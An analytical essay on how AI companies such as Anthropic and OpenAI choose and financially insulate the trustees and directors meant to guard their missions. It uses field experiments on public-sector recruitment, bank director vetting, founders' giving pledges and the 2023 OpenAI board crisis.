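In 2010, Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly split the 48 participating districts into two halves (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). Recruitment posters in one half used the phrase "boost your career" and listed the better jobs the work could lead to, while those in the other half read "Want to serve your community?" The job was the same in both halves. All recruits trained together for a year and learned about the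 same career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what they were promised.

The economists interviewed 1,585 candidates. To measure public spirit, they asked whether candidates expected to stay in the community, and had them choose which picture of two circles, labelled "self" and "community", fitted them best. The circles overlapped to a different degree in each picture. The career posters attracted people with better exam results. These people were also slightly less public-spirited on average, but that difference was too small to be sure of. Among the candidates with the best exam results, there was no difference in public spirit.

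Ashraf and colleagues explain this by arguing that able people, who could earn more elsewhere, will usually apply for a modest village job only out of concern for the people there. The local selection panels then chose mainly on skill. Being among the top three candidates in exam results raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the top three in public spirit raised it by only about 3 to 7. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. Despite fears that ambitious people would soon move on, only five of the 307 people who had started work had applied for training for a more senior post by 2019.

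Results from Mexico pointed the same way. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a federal programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. The programme randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. The higher wage attracted applicants who had earned more in their previous jobs and did better on an intelligence test. These applicants also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public service motivation, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. That difference is enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

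But the Mexican index came from a questionnaire in which applicants agreed or disagreed with 40 statements about public service, compassion and self-sacrifice. They filled it in as part of the exam for a job they wanted, so they had a reason to give admirable answers, and those who expected the higher wage had a slightly stronger reason. J-PAL notes that the researchers did not examine how well the applicants performed once hired. The experiment is good evidence that higher pay need not drive away people who say they are public-spirited, but weaker evidence about what those people do later.

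Advertising higher pay had the opposite effect in Uganda. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large charity that was recruiting women in 315 communities to give health advice and sell household goods. Earnings depended on sales and varied widely, so the leaflets could truthfully advertise different amounts. Each village's leaflets gave either the highest, the average or the lowest amount that existing workers earned. The highest figure attracted about three applicants for each vacancy, compared with two otherwise, but women who had already volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply.

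Deserranno then let the 301 women whom BRAC appointed donate money privately to a public health charity. Those recruited with the high figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the low one and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some of them probably left because they earned less than they had hoped, but differences in public spirit accounted for about 40% of the gap. Women who had volunteered in health care before were 13 points less likely to quit than those who had not.

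BRAC's guidelines already told its recruiters to favour women who valued the job's effect on the community, but this did not solve the problem because many of the most committed women had not applied. The charity has since changed its recruitment to emphasise volunteering more and earnings less, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

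Deserranno suggests that the results differ because applicants in Uganda knew less about the job. In Zambia and Mexico the employer was the government, and people knew roughly what a government job was. In Uganda both the charity and the job were new to the villages, and the job combined public service with selling. Applicants used the advertised earnings to guess which part mattered more, and high earnings made the job look like a sales job.

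### Who wants a position of trust

Two other studies asked whether honest people are drawn to public office. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked more than 600 university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody could catch a student lying about a single roll, but some students reported totals that almost never occur by chance. Students who reported high totals were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to government nurses, and those who reported high totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Answers to survey questions about corruption did not reliably predict which students wanted to work for the government.

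Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the reverse in Denmark, which has very little corruption. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) reports a similar dice game with students at the University of Copenhagen. The honest students wanted to work for the state, while the cheaters preferred better-paid private jobs. Deserranno notes that higher public salaries would make the pool of Danish candidates less honest and less motivated by public service.

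The most likely explanation is that people choose positions partly for what they expect to be able to do in them. An Indian student who is willing to cheat may see a government job as a source of bribes, while a Danish one may see only a modest salary. This matters for the guardians of AI companies because their positions have changed a great deal in a few years. In 2016, a seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board offered influence over a small research laboratory, but it now comes with the power to dismiss the directors of one of the world's most valuable companies. It therefore probably appeals to more kinds of people, and for more reasons.

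### From health workers to company directors

These experiments concern modest jobs, and nobody has run one on boards of directors, but some of the findings probably carry over. The Ugandan result is relevant because selectors can choose only among people who are willing to be considered. Companies recruit directors by invitation rather than with posters, but candidates still form an impression of what the seat is for. A guardian's position at an AI company resembles the Ugandan job more than the Zambian one because it is unfamiliar and combines a public purpose with a business. If the company presents it as a prestigious seat at a fast-growing firm, people who care mainly about safety may decline before anyone has tested their motives.

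The studies also give some reason to trust conduct more than words. In Uganda, giving away real money and having volunteered both predicted who would stay in the job. In India, cheating for small sums predicted absence from work. Selectors should therefore spend less time on a candidate's opinions about AI risk and more on what the candidate has done when principle and self-interest conflicted.

The Zambian finding about able people is harder to apply to a part-time board. A surgeon who takes a low-paid village post gives up a large income, which is some evidence of her motives. A famous economist or scientist who joins such a board also has many alternatives but can keep most of them, giving up only a few days a month in return for prestige and interesting company.

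A larger difference is that a supervisor can count a health worker's visits and notice within months if she stops making them, while a guardian may face only one important decision. Another is that the experiments measured averages over hundreds of people. A recruitment method that slightly raises average public spirit will help a health ministry with hundreds of posts to fill, but among four or five trustees the effect would be hidden by ordinary differences between individuals.

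### What a pledge and a sacrifice can show

A costly signal is an act that shows a person's motives because someone without those motives would seldom find it worth doing. It can be much better evidence than a promise. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people could plausibly fill a guardian's seat and that 30% of them are committed, meaning that they would hold firm in a conflict even at a personal loss. The selectors cannot tell which 300.

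The selectors could ask every candidate to pledge publicly to put the mission first. Perhaps 95% of the committed candidates would sign, but so would 80% of the others, who see no harm in it. Or the selectors could look for people who have already given up something valuable for a principle, such as a well-paid job. Suppose 40% of the committed candidates have made such a sacrifice, and 5% of the others have made one for some different reason.

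| What the selectors require | Committed people who pass (of 300) | Others who pass (of 700) | Share of those passing who are committed | Chance that four people who pass all hold firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 300 | 700 | 30% | Under 1% |
| A pledge | 285 | 560 | 34% | About 1% |
| A costly act | 120 | 35 | 77% | About 36% |

The pledge hardly helps identify committed candidates, because nearly all candidates sign it, committed or not. A test's usefulness depends on how much more likely committed candidates are to pass it than others. They are about 1.2 times as likely to sign the pledge and 8 times as likely to perform the costly act.

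The last column applies to a board of seven on which all four guardians must vote together to protect the mission. If they act independently, the chance that all four hold firm is the chance for one of them raised to the fourth power. This is 36% with the costly act and 1% with the pledge, so the board would probably fail even after the stricter test. If one of the other three directors were a reliable ally, three of the four guardians would be enough, and the chance of success would rise to about 78% with the costly act and about 11% with the pledge. A company that wants its mission to survive one mistaken appointment should therefore give its guardians more seats than they need.

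However, guardians may not act independently. People who share a background and choose one another as colleagues are likely to hold firm or give way together. If all four always acted alike, the chance that they all hold firm would be 77%, the same as for one guardian. The chance that they all give way would be 23%, compared with well under 1% if they acted independently.

Requiring a sacrifice also excludes 180 of the 300 committed people, many of whom never had the chance to give anything up. If the selectors know only 20 suitable candidates, about three will pass, too few to fill four seats. The test also becomes less reliable once people know about it. If ambitious candidates start making visible sacrifices to win a seat, and 20% of the uncommitted pass instead of 5%, the share of committed people among those who pass falls from 77% to 46%. Sacrifices are therefore most informative when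 people made them before anyone offered to reward them.

### The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic

The people who founded OpenAI in 2015 had publicly committed to the same mission, so their quarrel in 2017 is a good test of how much such a commitment reveals about motives. They had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Elon Musk, then the largest donor, wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

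That September, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Sam Altman to describe his and fellow founder Greg Brockman's doubts. He told Musk that the proposed terms could give Musk sole control over artificial general intelligence. Musk had said he did not want this, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown that control was extremely important to Musk. He told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and that Altman's stated reasons had changed. The talks broke down, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

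The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, in which each side had an interest in making the other look bad, and they don't settle what anyone really wanted. But they do show that the founders were still unsure of one another's motives after working together for nearly two years. A nominating committee that interviews a candidate for a few hours has much less to go on. The founders did learn something from the negotiation that they hadn't learned in two years of agreement, because each of them had to say how much power he wanted. Selectors could similarly ask candidates to accept limits on their own power, such as a fixed term, and note who objects.

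Resignation is often better evidence of a candidate's motives than a shared mission, because the person who resigns gives something up. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that they wanted to pursue their own vision of how to develop AI safely instead of arguing with someone else's. They gave up senior positions at a leading laboratory for a company that had no product and might have failed, which is evidence that they cared about how AI was developed.

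Leaving to found a rival is weaker evidence that Anthropic's founders would put the mission ahead of profit. An ambitious researcher with no interest in safety might also leave to start a company, because founders of successful companies become very rich. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. At that price, each founder's stake of about 1.4% was worth more than $13 billion. Nobody could have counted on this in 2020, and the founders have since pledged to give most of it away. Even so, leaving to found a rival is probably closer to the test that 20% of uncommitted people pass than to the one that 5% pass.

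Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is easier to interpret, because an uncommitted person would have had little reason to do as he did. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back former employees' shares, but he could not have known that it would.

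Even so, resigning to avoid taking part in a decision requires a different kind of courage from staying on as a guardian to persuade colleagues and win votes. A trustee who resigned at the first serious dispute could no longer vote to protect the mission when it was most at risk.

### What the companies appear to select for

Anthropic's choice of trustees has changed since 2023. Of the original five, only Paul Christiano was a technical AI safety researcher. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had worked on technology policy in the White House. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, led charities. Several of the five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and took the risk of AI catastrophe seriously before most people did.

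By October 2026, the trustees serving with Shah were Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, whose backgrounds are in national security, economics and physics. Anthropic has explained some of these choices. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. Anthropic (2026) quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitics and the balance of power between nations. Anthropic reported that when Bernanke joined, Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" during the 2008 financial crisis and called this the standard the trust looked for. Daniela Amodei commended Stubbs for following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. He had helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few astronomers expected.

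These are mostly reasons to think that the new trustees are capable and hard to intimidate. As head of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke made unpopular decisions with enormous sums at stake, and his reputation does not depend on Anthropic's approval. He may also know more than most trustees about the theory of choosing people for a mission, since Besley and Ghatak thanked him for comments on their paper. But his record does not show how he would weigh a small risk of catastrophe against the benefits of a new model, because he has not had to make that kind of choice. There was somewhat better evidence that the original trustees were concerned about AI risk, but somewhat less that they had experience standing up to powerful institutions.

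The change also has a practical drawback. None of the four trustees is an AI safety specialist by profession, so they depend more on the company or outside advisers to tell them when a model is dangerous. They may still make good decisions, as ministers and judges do on subjects they haven't studied, but only if they hear from people who disagree with management.

Cuéllar's case shows that a distinguished record may reveal little about what someone will do next. He had served in three presidential administrations and worked for years on how technology affects democratic institutions. Kahn reports that in August 2026, about seven months after joining the trust, he left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient toward the company as a trustee, and he may well believe that he can do more for the mission as an executive. But he joined the management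 that the trust had chosen him to oversee. Selectors could reduce this risk by asking candidates to agree not to work for the company for some years after leaving the trust.

In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of the Latin American digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets this as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the two men had used technology to reshape financial services and that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

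That is a good reason to put them on the board of a large company, but a less obvious one to put them on the Foundation's board, whose task is to make sure the mission comes before profit. Running a bank teaches people to take unlikely disasters seriously, and Vélez and Vince may turn out to guard the mission firmly. But Taylor's reasons concern the growth of the business, so outsiders have learned little about how either man would vote if safety required the company to grow more slowly.

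Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September, had a longer record on the question. He led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, then left in 2021 to found a nonprofit research centre. After serving as one of Anthropic's trustees, he went to work on AI safety for the United States government. He could almost certainly have earned far more at an AI company in those years. He made these choices before OpenAI offered him a seat, so they are the kind of evidence that carries more weight in the numerical example.

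He also published his views on the day of his appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these are rough personal estimates. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. A statement like this is riskier to make than an ordinary pledge. Few people who wanted only to be agreeable colleagues would start by criticizing the company, and Christiano would lose credibility if he later approved a reckless release without explaining why.

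However, the appointment is better evidence about Christiano than about OpenAI, because a company would want him on its board whether it took safety seriously or wanted only to reassure its critics. Christiano writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asks the public to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

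### How bank regulators vet directors

OpenAI took its two new directors from banking, an industry with a formal procedure for vetting people in positions of trust. A badly run bank can harm depositors and taxpayers who have no vote on its directors, so regulators in many countries assess whether each candidate is "fit and proper" and can reject those who are not.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, considers a candidate's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, available time, and contribution to the suitability of the board as a whole. British regulators look at honesty, competence and financial soundness, and banks must obtain references from a candidate's employers over the previous six years. Regulators can interview candidates and reassess them if new facts emerge. Anyone who knowingly misleads regulators may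 be committing a crime.

Much of this would also work for choosing the guardians of an AI company. Checking candidates' available time would identify those who already had several demanding jobs. Asking about the board as a whole would show whether any member understood the technology well enough to question the management. References would be especially useful if the selectors asked former colleagues about a time when the candidate had opposed an employer at some personal sacrifice, and what happened next. A candidate can prepare a good interview answer more easily than get several former colleagues to give matching accounts of the same event.

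The procedure can fail badly even at its ordinary task. In 2010 British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion in assets, when it had £47 billion. Newspapers then reported that he had bought illegal drugs, and the regulator eventually banned him from the industry. Britain introduced stricter rules for senior bankers in 2016.

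A more basic limit is that fit-and-proper tests are designed to find reasons to reject people, such as a criminal record, a hidden business tie or a lack of relevant knowledge. An honest and competent person who would put revenue first in every dispute would pass easily. Bank regulators can accept this because they do not rely on directors' goodwill alone. They also set capital requirements, inspect the books and can close a bank that breaks the rules.

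No public authority vets the people responsible for protecting the missions of Anthropic and OpenAI, and outsiders see only the name of the person chosen and a few admiring quotations. The companies could publish more, including the criteria they used and the conflicts of interest they found, without embarrassing anyone. Outsiders could then see whether the selectors had looked for evidence of candidates' motives, though not what those motives were.

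## Limiting the financial reasons to abandon the mission

Selectors can find out most of what a candidate owns, though they cannot see the candidate's motives. A director who loses no money when the company delays a product needs less resolve to vote for the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore tried several ways to separate their leaders' finances from the share price. This is fairly easy for a few part-time trustees but very hard for founders and employees, who hold much of their wealth in the company's shares.

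### How money can move a sincere person

Money is more likely to change which arguments guardians find convincing than to make them knowingly trade away public safety. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to settle a real lawsuit, an injured motorcyclist's $100,000 claim against a driver. Each student also privately guessed what a judge would award, and earned a bonus for an accurate guess. When students knew their side before reading the evidence, the two sides' guesses differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with about $6,900 and 6% when they learned their side afterward.

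The students had a reason to guess accurately, but knowing which side they were on still affected how they read the evidence. Evidence about the risks of a new AI model is usually more ambiguous than evidence about a traffic accident, so a director who owns shares may sincerely conclude that the model is safe enough.

A director or trustee who owns no shares can still face financial pressure. A fixed fee does not rise with the share price, but a trustee who relies on it has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. A director whose main employer sells to or buys from the company may hesitate to start a quarrel. Directors also get to know people who own shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. A director who votes this winter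 to delay a model could lower the price just before colleagues can sell for the first time.

### Disinterested trustees, recusal and capped returns

A guardian is financially disinterested if they have no shares or pay whose value depends on the company's commercial success. Anthropic's prospectus describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Their lack of a financial stake removes the most direct temptation from the people who elect most of the board. But the description doesn't cover the directors they elect, and companies often pay directors partly in shares.

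A trustee without shares may also depend on people who have them. Several of the original trustees led charities, and Anthropic's founders and employees plan to donate very large amounts of stock. The head of a global health charity, for example, might hope for a grant whose size depends on the share price. Nobody has shown that this affected any trustee's judgment, but a strict definition of financial disinterest would also cover a trustee's employer.

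Another safeguard is recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Recusal works well for a single contract with a director's other company, but badly for someone whose wealth is mostly in the company's own shares. Nearly every important decision affects the share price, and a founder who stepped aside from all those decisions could not run the company. Recusal also depends on colleagues knowing about the conflict.

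OpenAI's for-profit arm also capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their investment, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Investors who reached the cap would gain nothing from further growth, but the cap had no effect before then, and very few investments ever return 100 times. A much lower cap would have restrained investors sooner, but fewer of them would have accepted it. OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in 2025. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that OpenAI justified the restructuring partly by arguing that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of developing artificial general intelligence.

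### Sam Altman's missing shares

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a test case for withholding shares from a company's leader. He holds no direct equity, only what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview in which he said that the mission would come first if it ever conflicted with returns, even if the share price fell as a result.

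However, GeekWire reports that financial disclosures in Elon Musk's lawsuit showed Altman had more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. One is Helion, a nuclear fusion company whose board he used to chair. Altman acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, which some of these companies sell.

Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026) summarizes The Wall Street Journal's finding that Altman asked OpenAI to lead an investment of roughly $500 million in Helion. Some employees and directors were unaware of the proposal or uncomfortable with it. OpenAI refused, but acquired the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about half the capacity of all U.S. nuclear power stations. Helion, which is still building its first commercial plant,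 used the agreement to attract other investors, which raised the value of Altman's stake. A sensational Chinese account of the Journal's reporting, 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, puts that stake at $4.1 billion or more after Helion raised money in June 2026.

The refusal is some evidence that OpenAI's internal checks worked, and a company that needs so much electricity has legitimate reasons to deal with an energy company. But according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), the directors in 2023 were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's investments, and some who voted to dismiss him thought he had not disclosed enough for them to assess his conflicts. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating conflicts of interest where nonprofits' capital goes into for-profit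 companies. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects this to bring closer scrutiny of his portfolio.

Altman now calls his decision not to take equity a mistake, and says it has destroyed trust because most people do not think about the world that way. He has a point, though not quite for the reason he gives. If all of a chief executive's wealth is in the company's own shares, everyone knows where their financial interest lies, but if it is spread over dozens of suppliers and partners, only someone with the full list can tell. Asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true" than money, and no rule about shares addresses that motive.

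### Employees and suppliers as "superstakeholders"

The people who build the models would still have a financial interest even if no director did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on Hart and Zingales's point that small shareholders will sell to a "dirty" bidder because each feels little responsibility for the result. By their reasoning, a shareholder sells when g > p × h, where g is the gain from selling, h is what the shareholder would pay to prevent the harm, and p is the chance that this one decision determines the outcome.

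Suppose a shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting an offer for their shares, but would pay $20,000 to prevent the harm that would follow if the offer succeeded. A sole owner, whose decision settles the outcome, refuses. A small shareholder with a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome counts the harm as only $2 and sells. The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss, such as special voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations, all take power away from scattered shareholders.

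The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted such remedies but did not address a stronger source of pressure. Young companies cannot afford to pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power fully in cash, so they pay partly in shares. Owning shares changes how much risk these people want the company to take. If a plan is equally likely to triple the company's value or destroy it, an employee with only a salary gains nothing if it succeeds and is out of work if it fails. An employee who also holds $2 million in shares can expect them to be worth $3 million on average, and may think the gamble worthwhile.

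Such people also have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who can only sell. Employees can leave together and a supplier can withhold computing power, and either could cripple the company. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they combine this leverage with a large interest in future profits. OpenAI's employees had a great deal of money at stake when they threatened to leave in November 2023. A sale of their shares completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Between Altman's firing and his return, outside investors were withdrawing from purchases of employees' shares and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about how far money motivated the employees, and loyalty to Altman or anger at the board would have produced the same threat.

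The argument about suppliers has become stronger since the chapter appeared. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale, and Zinner reports that five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom, one of the five, supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay the rent on it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. If a delayed model reduced Anthropic's revenue, Broadcom might lose as a seller, as a lender and as a shareholder. The stock gives Broadcom no vote on general matters, but Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of bills due within a year, so it has reason to listen to its suppliers.

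However, one premise of the chapter no longer holds for Anthropic. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, so it could pay new employees more in cash and less in stock. This would be hard while rivals offer shares that might multiply in value, and it would not affect the shares that existing employees already own.

The chapter considers ways to keep paying in securities without rewarding profit alone. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it meets safety goals, and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and the most serious harm may appear long after the three years. A company could also borrow at low interest from investors who share its mission, on terms that turn the loan into shares if it abandons the mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so employees would have a financial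 reason to object to mission drift. But AI companies need tens of billions of dollars, and it would be hard to find enough lenders who will accept low interest for the sake of a mission. Someone would also have to rule that the company had abandoned its mission, and companies drift from a mission without openly deciding to abandon it.

### Employees who care about the mission

The main reply to the superstakeholder argument is that a company can choose its employees, as well as its directors, for their commitment to the mission, and that these employees will use their leverage to protect it. For example, in 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Many of them owned Google stock. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons. But the contract was tiny compared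 with Google's revenue, so giving it up cost little, and in 2025 Google removed the promise from its AI principles.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Within two weeks its board created the Safety and Security Committee, though it is unclear whether the resignation caused this.

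Resignations can also make a workforce less committed to the mission, even if no individual's values change. If 400 of a company's 1,000 employees would oppose a reckless release and 100 of them resign in protest, the share of objectors among the rest falls from 40% to 33%. Their replacements join a company already famous for making its staff rich, and Deserranno found in Uganda that prominent high earnings can put off the most committed applicants.

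Hart and Zingales's reasoning about small shareholders also applies to employees who stay. Suppose an engineer would give up $200,000 to prevent a reckless release, but thinks that one more objection has a 1% chance of stopping it. Speaking up is then worth $2,000 to the engineer, which the fear of annoying a manager or losing a bonus can easily outweigh. A petition helps because it lets people object together. Committed employees are therefore a more useful check on conspicuous decisions that a large group can rally against than on a series of small concessions.

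About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds its own, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (2026) reports that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees do. This is some evidence that those who take part care about more than money, because people who cared only about money would not join even at that rate. But a share pledged to charity still gives its owner a reason to want a high price, and the founders' promise has the same problem.

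### The founders' pledge to give away 80%

In January 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic's seven founders would each give away 80% of their wealth. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". At the time, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. At the offering price of $83 in November, each held shares worth about $20 billion, and Pollard puts the whole commitment at $112 billion.

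The prospectus describes a narrower promise, to give 80% of the founders' personal equity in Anthropic. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the prospectus also describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify their timing or recipients. The founders may give to charities, their own foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity while the donor recommends when and where to send it. A founder needs to keep only 2% of the shares they held at the time of the offering to retain a say in the founders' controlling vote.

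Since the founders have named no recipients, no charity is in a good position to sue if they change their minds. Experience with similar promises is discouraging. Signatories of the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of large fortunes, reported that only 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had done so. Anthropic's founders are much younger, and may do better because their promise is so prominent. They could remove the doubt by transferring the shares irrevocably to a charity.

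### A pledge and a delayed release

Even a pledge that everyone trusted would solve only part of the problem. A founder with $10 billion in shares might have to decide whether to delay a model for more safety tests. If the delay reduced the value of the shares by 5%, they would be worth $500 million less.

| | Founder's own loss | Loss to the causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | $500 million | None | $500 million |
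| 80% pledge | $100 million | $400 million | $500 million |

The pledge cuts the founder's personal loss by four-fifths, to $100 million. That loss should matter very little to someone who would still have $1.9 billion, so greed becomes a much weaker reason to release the model early.

But the causes lose $400 million, and a generous founder will care about that. Let v be how much the founder values a dollar for the causes relative to a dollar kept. With the pledge, the delay feels like a loss of 100 + 400v million dollars. That is $100 million if v is 0, $500 million if v is 1 (the same as for a selfish founder without a pledge), and $900 million if v is 2. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $400 million would save about 80,000 lives. A founder could sincerely believe that this outweighs a small and disputed risk from the model, and would find the argument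 easier to accept than an openly selfish one.

The same reasoning applies to much larger sums at Anthropic. By Faisal's figures, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion when the stock traded near $95, and about $144 billion at $87.64. That fall of less than 8%, which is ordinary for a new stock, cut future giving by $12 billion, not counting the founders' pledges. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, makes the same criticism of all these promises, that the amount given depends on the share price.

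The terms of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund strengthen this link. The fund started with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If a company worth $100 grew to $150 and the board added the 2%, the fund would more than double, from $5 to $10.50. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form rather than an independent charity to be free to give in different ways, including directly to workers who lose their jobs, and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. But the fund lacks the separate board and attorney general supervision that a charity would have.

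Investors' expectations add to the financial pressure to abandon the mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If a company had plainly told shareholders to expect costly delays, its share price might fall less when one came.

A more direct solution is to give the shares away early and let the charities sell them. If the founder in the example had already given $8 billion in stock to a charity that then sold it and bought a broad range of other investments, the delay would cost the founder $100 million and the charity almost nothing. The charity would miss any later rise in Anthropic's price, which may be why few donors hurry to do this when their stock is rising fast. For now, Anthropic's founders can't do this on a large scale because they have agreed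 not to sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. Each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, less than 2% of their stake.

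## Using the power to dismiss a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. This is the clearest case so far of an AI company's mission guardians acting against its management. The directors clearly had the legal right to dismiss him, so the case is useful for studying what guardians need besides legal power.

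### The legal power of a nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also warned investors that they might never make a profit and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

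By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the main operating company, but it had no seat on the board. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces how the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit owned a small company, which ran both the operating company Microsoft had invested in and the partnership that held the investors' and employees' stakes. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole business.

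According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, the bylaws let a majority of the board add or remove directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's directors to dismiss a chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, but his testimony on this point was a conventional account of nonprofit law.

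### Six directors and no spare vote

The board's membership changed a good deal between 2019 and 2024.

| Date | Employees on the board | Outside directors | Votes for a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis | 5 of 8 |
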